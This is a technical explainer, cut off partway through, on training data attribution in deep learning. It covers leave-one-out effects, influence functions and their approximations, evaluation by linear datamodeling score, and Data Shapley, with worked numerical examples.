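# Influence functions and data valuation in deep learning: why the usefulness of a training example depends on the state of the model

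## What does it mean for one training example to be useful?

Training data attribution means estimating how much a single training example, such as a labeled photograph or a passage of text, changed the behavior of a trained machine-learning model. Turning that estimate into a score for the example is usually called data valuation.

People want such scores mostly for practical reasons. An example with a wrong label tends to make a model worse, so sorting examples by value should put many of the labeling mistakes near the bottom, where a person can check them. Developers who cannot afford to train on everything they have collected need a way to choose which examples to use. Others want to explain a particular output by finding the training texts behind it. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a "data economy" in which scores such as Data Shapley, an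 averaging method with its own section below, would help divide money among the people whose data went into a model.

### How training changes a model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. It therefore points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

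For example, a model with a single parameter θ might predict y as θ times x. If θ is currently 1 and the training example is x = 2, y = 4, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 4, and the gradient is −8, so raising θ would lower the loss. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.05, one step moves θ from 1 to 1.4, and the loss on this example falls from 4 to 1.44.

Real training does the same with a batch, a small random selection of examples whose gradients the training program averages:

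new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

This is stochastic gradient descent. Most large models use a more elaborate optimizer, very often Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014). Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of recent squared gradients, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. At the default settings, a new gradient enters the first average with a weight of one tenth, and about a third of that contribution remains ten steps later. In the average of squared gradients, a contribution takes roughly 700 steps to fall by half. An example therefore keeps affecting the parameter updates after its batch has passed, and the same gradient can produce a large or a small step depending on what the averages already contain.

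For this reason, "model state" will mean the parameters at a given training step together with the optimizer's memory. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, likewise define the state of an Adam run as the parameters plus the two averages. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state. The Pythia language models were trained for 143,000 steps on about 2 million tokens per step, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) follows them through 20 checkpoints, half of them from the first 256 steps. The sequence of states in one run is its trajectory. The settings, the random starting parameters and the order of the data determine the trajectory. The last two usually depend on a random seed, so a new seed means a new trajectory even when the data stay the same.

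### The leave-one-out effect

The basic question is counterfactual: what would the model do if this example had been absent? To answer it, one needs something to measure the model on, normally a held-out example that took no part in training. It goes by the name of validation example, or query. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is then

loss on the query after training without the example − loss on the query after training with it

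If the loss is 0.57 without the example and 0.55 with it, the effect is +0.02, and the example is useful. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this kind of difference as the natural ground truth for attribution.

Papers use different sign conventions. Here, a positive value means that the example lowers the loss of interest, and a negative value means that it raises it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, so when its measurement is a loss, a helpful example has a negative value. Values that follow that convention need their signs flipped before they can be compared with the values here.

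Nobody can compute the leave-one-out effect by brute force for a whole modern dataset, because that would take one complete retraining per example. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that one training run took 6,300 GPU-hours for a language model that is small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The model reads text in windows of 2,048 tokens, so the dataset contains about 244 million examples. Leaving out each one in turn would take about 1.5 trillion GPU-hours, or around 175 million years on a single GPU.

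Leave-one-out retraining is possible at a small scale. For *LoRIF* (2026), Li, Le and colleagues picked 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, once on all the sequences and 50 more times, each time leaving out a different one of the 50. They did these 51 runs for each of 50 random seeds. This gave a good measurement of 50 examples but took 2,550 training runs. The other methods in the field try to get the same answer with less computation.

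### Three choices behind every value

The statement that a training example "has a value of 0.02" is incomplete unless it specifies the behavior measured, the change made to the data, and the training process that turns that change into a new model. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces this division. Two people who make different choices can rank the same examples in a different order, even if both compute their values without error.

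The behavior being measured is the easiest factor to overlook, because validation loss is such a common default. A page of French poetry may lower a model's loss on French but have no effect on arithmetic, or slightly harm it. Even for a single query, one could measure the loss, whether the top answer is correct, or how far its score exceeds the runner-up's.

We can describe changes to the training data as Ilyas and Engstrom do, by giving each example a weight that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 leaves the example unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it. We can also raise or lower the weight slightly, which is the idea behind influence functions, or add a new example. An example's measured usefulness can depend on which change we make. If a dataset contains two nearly identical copies of something important, removing either copy may have almost no effect, although the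 model would do much worse without both. The measured effect can also depend on how an example is removed. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers deleted the sequence from its batch of eight and trained on the other seven, leaving all later batches unchanged. Moving the next sequence up to fill the gap would have changed the makeup of every later batch, and the measured effect would have included the effect of that reshuffling.

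An example's usefulness also depends on which change to the training process one considers. One can retrain from scratch, train the finished model for one more step on the example, or return to the step that used the example, leave it out, and replay the rest of the run. All three are reasonable counterfactuals, and they can give different answers. In some settings, what the model learns also affects which data it sees next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that this change in future data is part of the example's effect. The same paper draws a general lesson from recent work, that one should state the quantity sought separately from the approximation used to estimate it. Otherwise it is hard to tell a bad estimate of that quantity from a good estimate of a different one.

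### The average run and the particular model

Random seeds complicate the choice of process further. Here are invented losses on one query, from four pairs of training runs in which both members of a pair share a seed:

| Seed | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.47 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.59 | +0.01 |
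| Average | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.02 |

The example helps a little on average, but it slightly harms the model trained with seed 2. Comparing the seed 2 model trained with the example to the seed 3 model trained without it would give an effect of −0.23, nearly all of which is due to the different seeds.

*f-INE* (2025) shows that the loss on individual test points varies considerably from run to run, and that the scores from three well-known attribution methods change when only the order of the training data changes. A developer who deletes data because it seemed useless in one run may find that it would have been useful in the next.

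A company deciding whether to buy a dataset for its next model should care about the average over possible training runs, since it does not yet know which run it will get. Someone who wants to know why an existing model gave a particular answer is asking about that one model. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish these questions by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. The first comes from the gap between the prediction and the average outcome over runs, which a better method can shrink. The second comes from the variation of individual runs around their average, which no method that looks only at the data can remove, because the data are the same in every run. Holding the seed and data order fixed, as in what they call single-model attribution, removes this variation and makes perfect prediction possible in principle. Single-model attribution is the harder problem,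 because averaging perfect single-model answers over seeds would also give the average-run answer, but the average-run answer does not determine the answer for each model.

Averaging over training runs can hide some of a training example's effects. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most, and another whose removal shifted it only modestly but made the runs disagree sharply with one another. The second point hardly matters by the usual measure, the change in the average, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants training to give repeatable results.

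### How to tell whether the scores are any good

Most evaluations of attribution methods report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which compares two orderings of the same items and ignores the sizes of the numbers. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the true leave-one-out effects of five examples are 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0 and −0.02, and a method scores them 9, 4, 6, 1 and −3. The method swaps the second and third examples but otherwise has the order right, so the rank correlation is 0.9. In the GPT-2 experiment, the two methods tested had average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects, so they recovered some of the true order but missed much of it.

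Because single removals take so much computation and have such small effects, the standard test removes many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed this test, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, trains a model on each subset and records the model's output on a query. The method being tested predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and observed outputs across the subsets, averaged over queries. According to Park and colleagues, the test requires training 100 to 500 models.

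A toy case has four examples, with values A = 4, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −2, and all six subsets of size two. A higher sum predicts a lower loss:

| Subset | Sum of values | Predicted rank (1 = lowest loss) | Observed loss | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A, D | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B, D | −1 | 5 | 0.60 | 6 |
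| C, D | −2 | 6 | 0.55 | 5 |

Two neighboring pairs have changed places, and the LDS is about 0.89.

There are several traps in reading an LDS. One is run-to-run noise. The target is supposed to be the average output over many seeds, but evaluators can afford only a few runs per subset, and the leftover noise pulls the measured score toward zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the distortion:

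measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of runs per subset, and λ is the variance between reruns on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. At the CIFAR-10 value, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five, so a mediocre LDS can be partly due to noise between reruns. The formula is for ordinary correlation of the raw numbers, but in their tests the rank version stayed within about 0.02 of it.

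Adding up scores is also a limitation, because a sum cannot represent that two examples are redundant, or that one helps only in the presence of another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a nonlinear predictor whose direct forecasts of retraining outcomes had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual outcomes. Reducing the same predictor to one score per group of training data gave an LDS of 0.386. The paper also points out that rank correlation doesn't measure magnitude, so a method could overstate every effect a thousandfold and still score 1.

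Finally, an LDS applies only to the three choices under which it was measured. Ilyas and Engstrom report 0.96 for their method and 0.25 for earlier methods on CIFAR-10, with the seed fixed and a random 1% of the data removed. That 0.96 is not comparable with a score from a test that removes half of the data and averages over seeds.

Even when the behavior, the kind of change, and the training process are fixed, an example's effect can still depend on the model's current parameters. In the one-parameter model from earlier, the example moved θ from 1 to 1.4. If θ had already been 2, the prediction would have been exactly right, the gradient would have been zero, and the same example would have changed nothing. Can a training example have one fixed value, or does it only have a value for a given model state and the training that follows?

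## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. It gives the rate at which the trained parameters would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. Multiplying that rate by the example's full weight estimates how the parameters would change if the example were removed.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. In 1974 Frank Hampel published a paper on the influence curve, which describes how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of observations at one value is mixed into the data. A mean moves in proportion to the distance between that value and the mean. This distance has no upper limit, so a single extreme observation can move the mean by any amount, while it can move a median only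 a little. Dennis Cook's 1977 paper used related reasoning to find the observations that most affect a fitted regression line.

Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Earlier work had dealt with small problems, such as one they cite from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters, for which a statistician can compute everything exactly.

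### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over n examples. At a minimum the loss is flat in every direction, so the average gradient is zero. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

average loss + ε × loss on z

The best parameters move by some small amount Δ, and at the new minimum the gradient of this new objective must again be zero. Two things contribute to that gradient. The average gradient was zero before the move, and after it is approximately HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The extra weight contributes ε times g(z), the gradient of the loss on z. Setting the total to zero and solving for the shift gives

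HΔ + ε g(z) = 0

Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the predicted shift in the parameters is (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z). The last step is the chain rule. A small shift in the parameters changes the loss on a query q by the dot product of the query's gradient and the shift:

estimated value of z = (1/n) g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

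This estimates the loss without z minus the loss with it, so a positive value means z is helpful. Koh and Liang's main formula has the opposite sign because it describes the effect of adding weight to an example.

The training gradient g(z) measures how strongly, and in which direction, the example z pulls on the final parameters. At a minimum of the training loss, the pulls of all the examples cancel out, so removing one lets the rest move the parameters slightly. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and pulls only weakly.

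The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. Where the curvature is high, the parameters move only a little, because the loss on the other examples rises steeply enough to balance the pull after a short move. Where the curvature is low, they move much further. For example, a pull of size 1 moves a parameter by 0.1 if the curvature is 10, and by 10 if the curvature is 0.1.

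The query gradient g(q) then determines whether the shift in parameters changes the query's loss. Even a large shift has no effect if the loss does not depend on the parameters that moved.

Koh and Liang checked that the formula needs all of its parts. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then recomputed the scores for a test image of a 7 with parts of the formula missing. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap to some degree. The full formula showed that many of the 7s were harmful. Training on a 7 drawn in an unusual way can lower the probability the model assigns to ordinary 7s being 7s.

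### A worked example

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and fit a single parameter θ by minimizing the average of (θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, which is 4. At that point the gradient for the 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the second derivative is 2 for every number, so H is 2. The predicted shift from removing the 10 is

¼ × ½ × (−12) = −1.5

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2. The prediction has the right direction but is a quarter too small.

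The error arises because the formula uses the curvature (the Hessian) for all four numbers, but removing the 10 also removes a quarter of that curvature. Dividing by the remaining curvature, 1.5, instead of 2 would give exactly −2. For a mean, the predicted shift is always (n − 1)/n of the true one, which is 75% for four numbers, 99% for a hundred and 99.9999% for a million. Using the curvature of the remaining data is called a one-step Newton update, and Deng and colleagues describe it as the starting point of TRAK, one of the scalable methods below.

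The chain rule adds another error because it treats the loss as a straight line in θ. If the query is 1, its loss is 9 at θ = 4 and its gradient is 6, so the estimated value of the 10 is 6 × (−1.5) = −9. The loss actually falls from 9 to 1, a leave-one-out effect of −8. Both values are negative, so the 10 counts as harmful either way. If the query is 3, the estimated value is −3, but the true effect is zero, because θ moves from one unit above the query to one unit below it, and the loss falls and then rises back to where it started. This error also shrinks as the dataset grows, since removing one number then moves θ less.

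### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires θ to be a true minimum of the average loss. It also requires the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, which guarantees that the inverse exists. The change must also be small. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first two conditions, and removing one example from a large dataset usually meets the third, but deep networks violate all three.

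Developers often stop training before a minimum, either to save computation or because further training would make the model worse on new data. Koh and Liang trained a small image network for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 steps still lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. When the average gradient is not zero, retraining without an example changes the parameters partly because the example is gone and partly because training has continued. Koh and Liang showed that for a single Newton step near a minimum, the effect of continued training is about the same whichever example we remove, so it need not change how the examples rank, but full retraining takes many more steps.

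The Hessian of a deep network usually has no proper inverse either. For example, the predictions of a model that computes a × b × x depend only on the product of a and b, so a = 1 and b = 2 give the same predictions as a = 2 and b = 1. The model's best solutions therefore form a curve along which the loss is constant. The curvature in that direction is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. A network with more parameters than training examples has many such directions. Before training reaches a minimum, there can also be directions of negative curvature, in which the formula reverses the sign of the predicted shift.

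Removing one example in a million changes the objective only slightly, but it can still change the result of training substantially. A network trained from random parameters can reach many different minima, and a slightly different run can end in a different one.

Second derivatives can also be undefined or uninformative. Many networks contain functions made of straight segments joined at a corner, and the second derivative is zero on the segments and undefined at the corner. Koh and Liang tested a linear classifier whose loss has such a corner, and the unmodified formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

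### Approximating the inverse

The Hessian has one entry for each pair of parameters. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would take around 60 petabytes to store. Inverting the matrix would be even harder, so every practical method avoids constructing it in full.

One way to do this relies on the fact that a computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector in roughly the time it takes to compute a gradient, without ever forming the matrix. An iterative solver uses many such products to find H⁻¹g(q) for one query. The result then needs only a dot product with each training gradient. Koh and Liang used two solvers. Conjugate gradients treats the inversion as a minimization problem, and each of its steps goes through the whole dataset. LiSSA uses only one example or a small batch per step and repeats the update

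new estimate = g(q) + (I − H) × old estimate

where I is the identity matrix. In one dimension, with a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the estimates run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward the right answer, 2. With a curvature of 0.01 the right answer is 100, and after a hundred terms the estimate has reached only 63. Stopping early therefore shortens the shift most in the flattest directions.

Damping has a similar effect by design. It adds a small positive number λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which turns a curvature of zero into λ and makes the inverse finite, provided that λ is larger than the magnitude of any negative curvature. For example, a curvature of 0.001 has an inverse of 1,000, which drops to about 91 when λ = 0.01. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values. There is no obvious rule for choosing λ, and Deng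 and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the scores can depend heavily on it.

A further step replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. A network's loss has curvature because the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs and because the outputs are curved functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first source of curvature and drops the second. For the usual losses it has no negative curvature, so any amount of damping makes it invertible. The dropped part is small when the model fits its training data closely but can be large early in training.

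The Gauss-Newton matrix is as big as the Hessian, so large networks need a more compact approximation. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores all interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each.

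K-FAC's saving comes from treating inputs and gradients as independent. Suppose the square of an input and the square of a gradient are both 1 on the same half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The average of their product is 0.5, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages and gets 0.25. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each of them again, which corrects some of this error. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared these approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. More accurate curvature consistently gave more accurate influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong curvature values caused most of the loss in accuracy.

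The same correction may matter less elsewhere. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) saw no clear improvement from it on GPT-2-type language models, so they kept plain K-FAC. However, their test used compressed gradients, which makes the two results hard to compare.

An iterative solver approaches the right answer but can need thousands of steps per query, while EK-FAC is fast but has an error that more computation doesn't remove. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines them in a method called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to guide the solver and needs only hundreds of steps. ASTRA's LDS (the rank correlation with retraining on random subsets) was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. On a convolutional image network, EK-FAC reached 0.25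 and the averaged version of ASTRA reached 0.6. Wang and colleagues also found that good scores depend on the low-curvature directions, which early stopping and heavy damping suppress.

The other family of methods shrinks the gradients themselves. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which typically compresses it from millions of numbers to tens of thousands or fewer. The curvature matrix of the compressed gradients is then small enough to invert directly. LoGra compresses the inputs and the output gradients of each layer separately, which avoids the need for a huge random matrix. TrackStar compresses the gradients, corrects them for curvature and then scales each one to length 1. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) mentions that TrackStar has been used on a language model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens. The paper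 ranks EK-FAC and ASTRA as the most faithful approximations, followed by TRAK and TrackStar, and then GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature.

The usual justification for random compression is that it roughly preserves distances between gradients. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that this is not enough to preserve influence scores, because the influence formula contains the inverse of the curvature matrix. A direction with very low curvature may contribute almost nothing to the distance between two gradients and still dominate their influence score.

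Scaling each gradient to length 1, as TrackStar does, also changes what the score means. It keeps a few examples with very large gradients from ranking at the top for every query, which is useful in a search for relevant texts. But two training examples whose gradients point in the same direction now get the same score, even if one gradient is a hundred times larger, so the score no longer estimates a change in loss. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether scores with so many modifications still approximate the leave-one-out effect.

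### What Koh and Liang tested

Koh and Liang's first test nearly met the conditions of the derivation. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, removed each one separately, retrained the model and measured the change in the test image's loss. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. LiSSA was also accurate, even though it sampled fewer examples in total than the dataset contains.

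They then tested the small image network that had not finished training. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. This result gave considerable support to the idea that influence functions work in deep learning, but the test conditions were favorable. The network had only 2,616 parameters. Retraining began from the trained parameters rather than from scratch, so the new model was likely to stay close to the original. Choosing the examples with the largest predicted effects also made a high correlation more likely, because large effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

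In one application, Koh and Liang used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted was strongly helpful, and the other three were strongly harmful. The problem was not apparent from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

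In another experiment, they flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They ranked the emails by self-influence, which uses each training example as its own query. Checking the emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish. For a simple classifier based on pixel distance, the most helpful training images for a test fish were mostly of similar-looking fish. For a neural network in which only the last layer was trained, some of the most helpful images were of dogs. Both models classified the test fish correctly but relied on different training images, so an example's value depends on the model as well as the query.

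### What the damped formula computes in a deep network

Later experiments found a much poorer match between influence functions and retraining in deep networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argued that the formula fairly accurately approximates a quantity other than the effect of retraining, which the paper called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

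The PBRF is the result of a modified kind of retraining. It starts at the current parameters, whether or not training has converged, and minimizes

average change in the training predictions − (1/n) × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the current parameters

The first term is a Bregman divergence, which uses the loss function to measure how far the new predictions are from the old ones. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two predictions and does not depend on the true labels. The second term favors parameters that increase the loss on z. The third is the damping term. The PBRF therefore describes how the model would change if we made it worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters as close as possible to their current values.

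If we treat the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and the loss as quadratic in the outputs, the influence formula with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix gives the exact solution to this problem. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the formula as the exact influence for a different object, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same matrix and also aims to estimate the PBRF.

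The four numbers from earlier show the difference. Suppose that training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at θ = 3, before it reached the mean:

| Procedure, starting from θ = 3 | New θ | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Finish training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 | 4 | +1 |
| Finish training on 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | −1 |
| PBRF for removing 10, without damping | 0.67 | −2.33 |
| Influence formula for removing 10 | 1.25 | −1.75 |

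Retraining without the 10 lowers θ by only 1, because finishing the training with the 10 included would have raised θ by 1. The difference between the two retrainings, −2, is the effect of removing the 10. The PBRF leaves out the effect of further training by penalizing changes to the model's current predictions. The formula's estimate falls a quarter short of the PBRF because, as before, it ignores the removed number's contribution to the curvature.

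Bae and colleagues split the difference between the influence estimate and full retraining into five parts by changing one thing at a time:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and retraining from the finished ones.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty, which holds the parameters near their current values.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the true labels with the model's current predictions, which removes the effect of further training.
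- The linearization error comes from the straight-line approximation.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

For each network they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and ran every version of the retraining. They measured each part as the average distance between the outputs of the two models concerned:

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
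|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumor data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In every network, the first three parts are much larger than the last two. The last two make up their largest share in the transformer, about 5% of the total. A better solver could therefore bring the estimate closer to the PBRF, but not much closer to the result of retraining.

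The rank correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss, all for networks trained on handwritten digits, lead to the same conclusion:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
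| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, the individual correlations are rough, but the pattern is clear. The estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the results of retraining from scratch, but they tracked the PBRF well in every network except LeNet, where the match was moderate. Koh and Liang's 0.86 should be compared with the middle column, since they also retrained from the finished model. Their higher figure is probably partly due to the tiny network and the choice of the most influential examples.

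Bae and colleagues also tried the subtraction from the four-number example. They continued training once with the full data and once with one example removed, and took the difference. This raised the rank correlation with the influence estimates from −0.14 to 0.53 on handwritten digits, and also raised it on the three other datasets they tried. Much of the apparent failure was therefore due to the extra training itself rather than the removal of the example.

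How useful this makes influence functions depends on the task. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images and ranked the images by self-influence under the PBRF. Checking the top 20% found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions gave similar results. This task only requires a score that picks out examples that conflict with the rest of the data. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be better without a certain document needs the effect of retraining from scratch, and the first column of correlations suggests that influence functions estimate this poorly.

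### Only the final model enters the formula

Both gradients and the Hessian in the influence formula are computed at the final parameters, so an example's score doesn't depend on when training used it. If the same sentence appears in a language model's training data at step 100 and again at step 90,000, both copies have the same gradient at the final parameters and get the same score, even if the first copy changed the model considerably and the second barely changed it.

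Influence functions use gradients computed at the final parameters, and these gradients contain no record of the order of the training data. This doesn't matter for a problem with a single minimum, because training reaches the same parameters whatever the order, but in a deep network the order affects the final parameters.

The one-parameter model from the previous section gives an extreme case in which the formula misses an example's effect entirely. The model predicts θ times x, starts at θ = 1 and trains only on the example x = 2, y = 4 until θ reaches 2. It then fits the example perfectly, so the example's gradient is zero and the formula gives it a value of zero. Without the example, θ would have stayed at 1, and the loss on a query with x = 1 and y = 2 would have been 1 instead of 0. The true leave-one-out effect is therefore +1. Deng and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem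 in real networks, where examples that the model has learned to predict confidently tend to rank as uninfluential.

Ilyas and Engstrom define the influence function more generally, as the derivative of the final model's output with respect to each example's weight, taken through the whole training procedure. When the loss is convex, so that every minimum is equally good, this derivative has a simple closed form. Deep networks have no such closed form, so computing the derivative exactly requires working back through the training steps.

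## How does Data Shapley assign a value to an example?

Data Shapley gives each training example its average contribution to a model's performance, taken over all subsets of the other training data. The leave-one-out effect, which influence functions estimate, uses only the subset that contains all the other examples, so two copies of an important example can both have an effect near zero. Data Shapley also counts the subsets that contain neither copy, where adding one makes a large difference.

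The formula, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how people who produce something together might divide the proceeds. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to training data. Jia and colleagues were working with a large US hospital to build a data market where patients would submit parts of their medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. They needed a way to divide the payments among the patients.

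### The formula

Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the subset S, for example its accuracy on a validation set. V is known as the utility function. The marginal contribution of example i to S is

V(S with i) − V(S)

For a dataset of n examples, the Data Shapley value of i is

(1/n) × sum over sizes k = 0, 1, …, n − 1 of the average marginal contribution of i to subsets of size k

Every subset size therefore counts equally.

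Jia and colleagues give an equivalent description. Suppose the examples join the dataset one at a time in a random order, and we train a new model from scratch after each arrival. The value of an example is the average change in performance when it joins, over all possible orders. The order in which examples join the dataset is different from the order in which a single training run uses them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, describe a case small enough to work by hand. A validation set has equal parts from three sources, A, B and C, and a model gets a part right only if its training data include that source. Owners 1 and 2 both hold the same data from A and B, and owner 3 holds data from C. The contributions to accuracy are:

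| Order of arrival | Owner 1 adds | Owner 2 adds | Owner 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Owner 1's data are worth 2/3 to a model that has not yet learned from A and B, and nothing to a model that has. Each marginal contribution depends on what the model has already learned from the other data. Data Shapley averages over many such states to give a single value, here 1/3, which is not what Owner 1's data are worth to either model.

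### The four axioms

Four conditions together determine the formula:

- Null player: an example that never changes performance, whichever subset it joins, has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that always make the same contribution have the same value. A variant called asymmetric Data Shapley drops this condition.
- Linearity: the value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of the two values. An example's value for accuracy on a validation set is therefore the average of its values for the individual validation examples.
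- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to the performance of the full dataset, minus the performance with no data.

The leave-one-out effect also satisfies the first three properties, but not efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou list only those three, and are therefore mistaken in saying that they determine the formula up to a constant factor. In the example above, the leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 1/3, which add up to 1/3 rather than the total accuracy of 1. They could be rescaled to add up to 1, but Jia and colleagues proved that rescaled leave-one-out effects generally violate linearity.

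### Estimating the values

A dataset of 1,000 examples has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so nobody can train a model on each. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders instead, in a procedure called truncated Monte Carlo:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
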